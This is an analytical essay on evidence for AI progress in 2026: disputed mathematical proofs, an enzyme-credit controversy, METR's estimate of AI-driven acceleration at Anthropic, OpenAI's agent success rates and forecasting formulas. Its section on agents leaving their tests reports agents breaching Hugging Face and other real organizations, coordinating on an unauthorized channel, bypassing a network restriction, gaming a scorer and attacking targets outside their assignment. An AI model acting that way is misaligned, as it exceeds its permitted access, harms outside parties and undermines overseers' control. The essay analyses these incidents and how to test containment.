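The second of these went wrong in OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim. On 8 September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but mathematicians who study the paper won't learn why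 the checked proof works.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the agents spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 on the Lean version. The institute has said only that the problem was "apparently" solved and that the proof needs checking. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, the case still shows that the agents could complete a very hard proof, but not that they could have found the approach.

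On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, which outsiders can check to very different degrees. One disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that certain logical puzzles have no fast general solution. OpenAI published the argument and a Lean proof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the researchers who proposed the conjecture are examining the result, unpaid, and have stressed that taking part does not certify it. OpenAI also released a proof extending the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a thin needle in a small space, to any number of dimensions.

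The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, but the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The proof adds nothing to the public evidence about what AI can do until other people can read it.

### The enzyme claim

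Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September, Anthropic credited Claude with a part in a biological discovery, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) gives a different account from a research group in Copenhagen, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

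The two accounts can both be true, since "helped" covers anything from tidying up an analysis to having the decisive idea. Laboratory work can confirm an enzyme's claimed function, but not who worked out that function. An independent reviewer would need to see what the group gave Claude and what Claude produced to determine what it added. The cost of the discovery also depends on Claude's contribution. If the group's findings were essential, the cost includes four years of the group's work, and the model's computing time could be a small part of the total.

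Many discoveries made with AI will combine human and AI work. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said in the autumn that its Muse Spark model, used through the ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems. Such cases are good evidence that a model is useful to experts, but weak evidence about what it could do without them.

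### Agents that left their tests

Companies like to announce discoveries, so published discoveries overstate how often models succeed. Companies also have reasons not to disclose accidents and can't report the ones they haven't noticed, so more accidents have probably happened than have been published.

In July 2026 agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and should have stayed inside the test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

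METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were trying more to understand how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

The share of agents that joined, about 58%, is a poor estimate of how often agents behave like this. The agents were in contact, so one agent's plan could spread to hundreds of others. Statistically, this is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

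At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month OpenAI, which was about to pause some of its training, said that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network restriction and asked an outside chatbot questions.

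Together, these reports leave little doubt that agents can act outside the limits their developers intend. They can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because the companies have not published how many similar tests ended without trouble.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI, the UK government's testing body, has published a figure that does have a denominator. It monitored 122 runs and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning things that the agent did without authorization, in 10 of the runs. The rate is

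10 / 122 ≈ 8.2%.

The 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs average about 0.16 per run. Several actions in one run may all follow from a single decision, so the share of runs with an unsanctioned action is a better measure. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 4.5% to 14%. Even if AISI had seen no unsanctioned actions in the 122 runs, the data would still have been compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%.

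The 8% applies to AISI's test conditions, in which the safeguards were off and the agents had open access to the internet. Developers build safeguards partly to block such actions, so some of the ten runs might have ended harmlessly with them on. Internet access gave the agents opportunities that many agents in ordinary use don't have. For example, an assistant that can edit only one company's spreadsheets can't interfere with a stranger's server. Ordinary users also assign different tasks, and most of those give agents no reason to break the rules.

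All this suggests a lower rate in ordinary use, though nobody can calculate how much lower from these runs. A much lower rate could still matter. If it were a thousandth of AISI's, about 82 of every million runs would include an unsanctioned action. Many of those actions might be trivial, since an unnecessary web request counts the same as an intrusion.

In another set of tests, AISI compared two models under the same conditions in a simulated environment. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, carried out a complete attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Neither model had been asked to carry out these attacks. The shared conditions make the two rates comparable, but neither rate predicts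 what would happen in ordinary use. The tests also don't show why the newer model did this more often. GPT-6 Astra may have been more willing to attack, or the older model may have tried just as often and failed more.

### Ability, tendency and containment

That uncertainty applies to all the incidents. An agent can cause harm outside its test only if it is able to carry out the harmful action, it attempts the action, and the barriers around it fail. A report of a breach shows that all three conditions were met, but people tend to read it as proof of whichever one they were already worried about.

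The incidents are strongest as evidence of ability, because Hugging Face and the organizations that Anthropic's models breached were real targets, unlike AISI's simulated company network. They don't show that agents could break into any company, because the reports cover breaches that succeeded, and some organizations are much better protected than others.

These cases are weaker evidence about tendencies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already taking a hacking test, which required them to break into systems, and their fault was attacking one outside the test. METR's interpretation of their motive suggests an extreme form of reward hacking. Reward hacking is a real problem that could appear in other kinds of work, but it differs from wanting to do damage or escape control.

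Anthropic's cases are even harder to interpret. If a faulty set-up connects a hacking exercise to the real internet, a model may attack a real company's computers because it mistakes them for part of the exercise, or it may recognize that they are real and attack anyway, disregarding a limit it could be expected to respect. The damage is the same either way, and only the model's instructions and its record of reasoning can help to distinguish the two. That record is imperfect evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

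The evidence of weak containment is clear and depends least on theories about AI. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated while they were exchanging tens of thousands of messages. Anthropic's evaluations could reach systems that should have been inaccessible. These were failures by people, who could have prevented them without changing the models.

Testers can separate the three by changing one thing at a time. They could run the same agent with and without an explicit instruction to stay within the test, which would show how far it respects limits. They could ask it to attack a simulated target, which would measure its ability whether or not it would attack unprompted. They could also put a weaker agent in the same faulty environment to see whether the barrier had failed completely or was only too weak for the newest model. The second kind of failure is a bigger problem for developers,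 because a barrier that passes every test with current agents can still fail with next year's.

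## Records of AI use inside companies

AI developers use their own models for much of their research, and they log how the models perform. The main fault of announced discoveries is that they leave out failures. The logs include failures, and they cover real work instead of prepared tasks. However, the logs have no comparison group, and the companies choose which records to publish.

Two sets of company records came out in November 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI published success rates for its research agents, and the writer Ramez Naam concluded that the agents reliably complete only tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Both conclusions could be true, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save its users a lot of time.

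### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. According to the extracts that thezvi quotes, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code written, and records of spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

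The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which an acceleration appears as an upward bend. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

METR estimates, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on tasks that require judgment may have sped up less.

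The result depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent internal models, whose training finished between July and October. The newer models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

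The confidence interval also applies to only one way of analysing the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The central estimate is still the best single guess, but an interval that starts at 1.5 understates the uncertainty.

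### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR thinks AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The public part of its argument relies mostly on elimination. Something must have changed at Anthropic to cause the acceleration, so METR examined possible causes other than AI.

Growth in computing power would explain the upward bend in the line only if that growth had sped up, and METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025, and compute that multiplies by the same factor each year should produce a straight line on an index of this kind.

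That finding doesn't cover all the ways a company can spend money. It can also spend more on data, staff and the many small experiments that come before a large training run. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have argued that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. The two explanations also overlap. When a company pays to run thousands of agents, an economist may count the bill as an input, while METR counts the agents' work as a contribution from AI.

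METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as explanations for the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. This is convincing for a single breakthrough, which should raise the trend line once without changing its slope. It is less convincing for hiring, because a company whose staff grows faster every year could sustain a faster pace. METR saw the headcount figures, but outsiders can't check how much the conclusion depends on them.

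Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company behind its competitors can copy ideas that others have already shown to work, and Naam thinks much of the acceleration in the public record came from this. The fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models fits his view. But METR presumably had only those companies' released models, which lag behind their internal ones, so the comparison may understate how much the whole field sped up. Other companies also use AI for research, so some of the remaining 1.4 could be an effect of AI.

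OpenAI's figures give some support to the catch-up explanation. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, even though its researchers use agents very heavily. The comparison is loose, because the two figures cover different periods and models, and both periods include months in which AI was already helping.

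Finally, the baseline may be too low. METR itself lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was a quarter faster than the baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

No single rival has to explain the whole speed-up, since several could each explain a part. Suppose that the baseline was a quarter too low and that other inputs had raised the pace by 20%. The effect left for AI would be

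1.9 / (1.25 × 1.2) ≈ 1.27.

That would be a large effect for one tool to have on a whole company, but it is far less than a doubling. The public evidence does not rule it out.

The initial speedup in late 2025 is also not good evidence of AI's effect, because METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role then and that AI's share grew afterwards. For the faster pace to continue, AI's contribution had to grow as those causes faded. This is plausible, because the models became much better during 2026, but it means that most of the case for AI's effect rests on the months after the initial speedup.

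The 80% is also a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra progress equals 90% of the old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 72% of the old pace. By this calculation, the company would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The table shows how much AI adds under other assumptions.

| Total acceleration | Added by AI if its share is 50% | Added by AI if its share is 80% |
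|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 15% of the old pace | 24% |
| 1.9 times | 45% | 72% |
| 3 times | 100% | 160% |

The estimates vary enough to matter for policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, but if the lower estimates are right, the company is still well below it.

### What readers have to take on trust

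METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on that information, which they did. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and some of the removals are hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

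Readers can therefore see the growth estimate and its confidence interval, but most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing, as is the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, it changed its view several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. Without the analysis, outsiders can't tell which of those changes were right.

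Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He gives two reasons for them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The details are commercially valuable, and publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. The second reason is serious, but it also means that the public will find a claim of acceleration hardest to check when it is true.

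METR does not accept payment for its work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic. After comparing the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR said the public report understated the acceleration.

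The removed evidence seems to have changed some people's minds. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When people with access to the data change their minds, outsiders have some reason to do the same. But that is a weaker reason than seeing the data, particularly since METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

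### Staff who feel 12 times faster

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, the average estimate with Claude Mythos 5 was half that.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons: people put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already given little weight to the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR had also found in its first trial of programmers that people judge their speed with AI badly.

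Even honest and accurate answers could fit with a doubling. Suppose that AI makes people 12 times faster at a fraction f of the company's work and doesn't affect the rest. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

The company works twice as fast if f is 55%, and a little under six times as fast if f is 90%. The slow part soon takes up most of the time, and in AI research that part includes waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

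People may also count work that they would otherwise have left undone. If an engineer uses a model to build a chart in an hour that would have taken 12 hours by hand, the task was done 12 times faster. But if nobody would have spent 12 hours on it, the company has gained only the value of the chart.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic about how well its agents perform. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

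The rates differ greatly by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others that iXBT and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* cite from the same report. Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
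| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents do worst on the code that runs finished models, which is a little surprising because a program can check whether that code works and is fast. The code is probably large, specific to OpenAI and closely tied to its hardware, so an agent may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. A task can be easy to check and still be hard for reasons that ordinary training problems don't cover.

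OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, suppose they delegate only monitoring tasks and the hardest coding tasks, and agents' success rates stay at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to about 47%, even though the agents have not improved.

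The records could also understate progress, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which lowers the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this bias, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could get a less biased estimate by saving a sample of the tasks from March, with the code as it was then, and giving them to the newest agents.

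### Sixteen minutes or several hours?

Naam uses these company records to challenge the best-known charts of AI progress. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the agents' time horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

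Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons projected from Epoch AI's index at five points per doubling. The projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario, which describes very fast progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

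OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. One can treat tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, then draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month and read off the time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
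| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, though partly by coincidence, because he first adjusted OpenAI's data upwards. It is also sensitive to small changes in the October rate for the longer tasks. If that rate had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under ten minutes. The 50% horizon would hardly change, because it is much closer to the measured tasks.

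The agents' horizon at an 80% success rate barely grew in seven months, which is Naam's point. But at 50%, it grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's latest series. The claim that real-world progress has fallen far behind the benchmarks therefore depends heavily on which success rate is used.

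### Why the records show shorter horizons

Real tasks can fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent, such as unclear instructions, impossible requests or broken tools. If one task in ten is impossible to complete, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the measured 80% horizon will be much too short. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Naam's figure for OpenAI includes an adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and he says uncertainty about the size of this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

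The two sources also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, who take far longer than its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would take, its records would list the same task as much shorter. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast, but replies that the gap is larger than that. Still, a factor of ten would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings. At one doubling every four months, the benchmarks would be about seven months ahead of real work.

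This reply explains most of the gap in length but not slower growth, because a constant factor doesn't change the doubling time. It also doesn't make the longer horizons an accurate description of experienced researchers' work.

Researchers also don't give agents a random sample of their work. They may keep short tasks for themselves because explaining them would take as long as doing them, and they may give agents tasks that will probably fail because they lose little if that happens. Both habits lower the agents' success rate. However, researchers probably don't delegate tasks that they are sure an agent would fail, which raises it. Company logs contain the kind of task that programmers held back from METR's second trial, but nobody has measured how long such tasks would have taken without AI.

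The strictest requirement in OpenAI's measure is that the agent finish the task alone. An agent that works for three hours, goes wrong once and recovers after a one-sentence correction doesn't meet it, although it may have saved its user most of a morning. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous work. A short horizon for unsupervised work at OpenAI is therefore compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. It is stronger evidence against the prediction that AI systems will soon run AI research without people.

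### More activity than output

Agent use has grown much faster than any measure of results. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, up from $1,500 in September and just over $600 in mid-August. For the heaviest tenth of users, agents cost at least $23,000 a day.

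These figures measure what goes into research. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and a more expensive model would raise the total even if nobody ran more agents. Agents that work longer because they are stuck also add to the count. In September, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers had also received more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments in any case.

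Companies often cite how much code they produce because it is easy to count. Anthropic has said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, stresses that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still argues that if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree.

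A standard economic model shows how such an argument can work. If coding has weight a in research and everything else has weight 1 − a, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8 to the power a. Output doubles if a is one third and rises 2.8-fold if a is one half. If half of the new code adds nothing, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and with a at one third, output rises 1.6-fold instead of doubling.

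Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that much of the extra code adds little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase. The effect therefore shrank as the measure moved from code to releases, which are closer to what programmers are trying to produce, and then to downloads, which are closer to what users value. The ratio may not carry over to a frontier laboratory, where much of the code exists to run one experiment and never reaches a user. But OpenAI also says of its own records that more lines of code do not necessarily mean more progress in research, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

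OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without them, the agents multiply each person's output by at least 10/6, or about 1.7. The same reasoning gives about 1.4 for the computing power answer. The trades were hypothetical, and output is not strictly proportional to staff or computing power, but these figures are much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to 12.

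### Who has the ideas

If AI only carries out people's plans, research can go no faster than people can think of good plans. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. They credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights, and that another had the main idea himself but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and safety still credited only people for that model.

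A few interviews can't establish a trend, and people may forget where an idea came from or prefer to think it was theirs. But the answers fit the other evidence on judgment tasks. Researchers complained that the agents lack taste in choosing what to study and produce poor work that needs close checking. Still, one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

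Anthropic's index of AI research estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September, Anthropic reported that this share had grown from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That growth could still be consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly assists, if Claude leads mainly the more routine projects. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

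Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A model might rate work that resembles its own too highly, or count a detailed written plan as a decision to pursue it. These errors could also differ between models, so switching models could raise the ratings even if the work had not changed. Anthropic could test for these problems by having the same model rate both months, and by asking the researchers on a random sample of projects who chose the question and who decided when to stop.

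## Forecasts and expert surveys

People who argue for early preparation often give a date by which they expect much more capable systems. The simplest way to estimate that date is to choose a task length, such as a month of human work, and extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches that length.

### From a trend to a date

If the doubling time stays the same,

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

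The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. For example, going from one hour to eight requires three doublings, or one year if each takes four months.

The target here is an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one working month (167 hours). In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 186 minutes on METR's tasks. The target is 54 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 5.75 times. It would have to double 9.3 times from 16 minutes, Naam's adjusted figure for agents doing real research tasks at OpenAI. The table uses both the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the seven months from METR's original study.

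| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 186 minutes on METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 21 months (end of 2027) | 40 months (summer 2029) |
| 16 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks, October 2026 | 33 months (summer 2029) | 65 months (early 2032) |

The starting point affects the date almost as much as the slope does. Moving from the first row to the second adds 13 or 25 months, while moving from the first column to the second adds 20 or 32. But small errors in the starting point make little difference. Naam's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours instead of 186 minutes, which would bring the date forward by less than three months.

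The two starting points come from different models and methods, so the gap between them reflects more than the difference between tests and real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap, with horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. At the faster rate, that would delay the target by four to six months. The same post puts the 50% horizon on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to verify at about 20 times METR's figure. A model's time horizon therefore depends on the type of task, and the formula gives a different date for each type.

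Growth on real tasks may also be slower. By the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, its agents' 80% horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. At that pace, it would take almost two years to double and about 18 years to reach the one-month target. But the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same months, and at that pace would reach one month in less than three years. The 18-year figure deserves little weight, because changing one success rate by two percentage points would change it greatly. Still, estimates from the same records can differ by 15 years, depending on how reliable the agents have to be.

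### Why the trend could bend

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, and its forecast changes substantially if that time gradually shrinks or grows. With a starting value of 16 minutes and a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the target is 33 months away. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the target is 22 months away. If each takes 10% more, it is 51 months away. In the shrinking case, infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so the curve goes to infinity at that point.

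In some economic models of an "intelligence explosion", growth becomes infinite in a finite time, which can't happen in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such an explosion is harder to achieve than those models suggest, because the time for each round of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each round includes training a large model on a limited number of chips, there is a limit to how short it can get. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long while.

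The main reason to expect the trend to steepen is AI R&D acceleration, which METR thinks has already contributed to a rough doubling of Anthropic's pace. Revenue from better models can also speed up progress by paying for more chips and data.

The main reasons to expect a slowdown are limits on what companies can keep scaling up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 figures, attributes much of the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while barely changing its total budget. Once the share reaches half, the amount can at most double unless the total budget grows. The post therefore forecasts slower progress starting in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to a seven-month doubling time. METR's November update showed no slowdown on its benchmark tasks, but the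 forecast also covers 2027.

The total budget has limits too. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the forum post estimates that sustaining this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. New data centres also need electricity and local consent, and local opposition stopped at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. These constraints matter less if companies find improvements that require little extra compute. The post argues that reinforcement learning was one such improvement, because horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without a faster rise in computing costs.

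Data could also run short, particularly outside programming. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. In most cases the data doesn't exist, so a model that learns more from each example wouldn't help. Simulations wouldn't help either, because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. Since AI companies produce a huge amount of data about their own work, this is a weak objection to the idea that AI research could be automated, but a much stronger one to the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce systems that are expert at everything else.

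### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when such an acceleration would occur. Fully automating research would not guarantee it, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

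Their feedback loop has three links. Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × c × e > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. The number c measures how much capability responds to better algorithms, and e measures how much research effort responds to capability.

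Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1 because the compute needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of about three each year, while research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which models have gained about 6.5 points each time their training compute has grown by a factor of e (the base of natural logarithms, about 2.7). Better algorithms should have the same effect as more compute, so c is about 6.5. The product is then greater than 1 only if the third elasticity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra index point, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

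There is hardly any direct evidence on this last number. As a rough upper estimate, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's survey of its staff, who thought Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. In February 2025, when the company's best model scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8, studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

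or 9% per point, well below the threshold. The survey answers are very probably too high, and researchers' labour is only one input to research, so the true figure for this period is probably lower.

However, the average over those 16 points may hide a recent rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A new model exceeds the 15% threshold if it doubles research productivity while scoring fewer than five points higher than the previous model.

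The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With research inputs still tripling, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% figure would be high enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster, which would reduce r unless algorithms also improved faster. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR research note (2026), two of the Cunningham team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

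A loop below the threshold can still amplify improvements substantially. With 9% per point, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6. An initial improvement then leads to a second one 60% as large, a third 36% as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a process that would fade if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

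The loop could also run fast for a while and then stall. Suppose two parts of training each account for half of the cost, and AI helps improve only one. Even if AI makes that part free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts and think they are most likely in work that is easy to verify.

### The AI Futures Project's November revision

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, makes some of the most detailed forecasts of this process. It defines the first two of these milestones by what an AI company would choose. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The third,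 Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, and so could automate all white-collar work.

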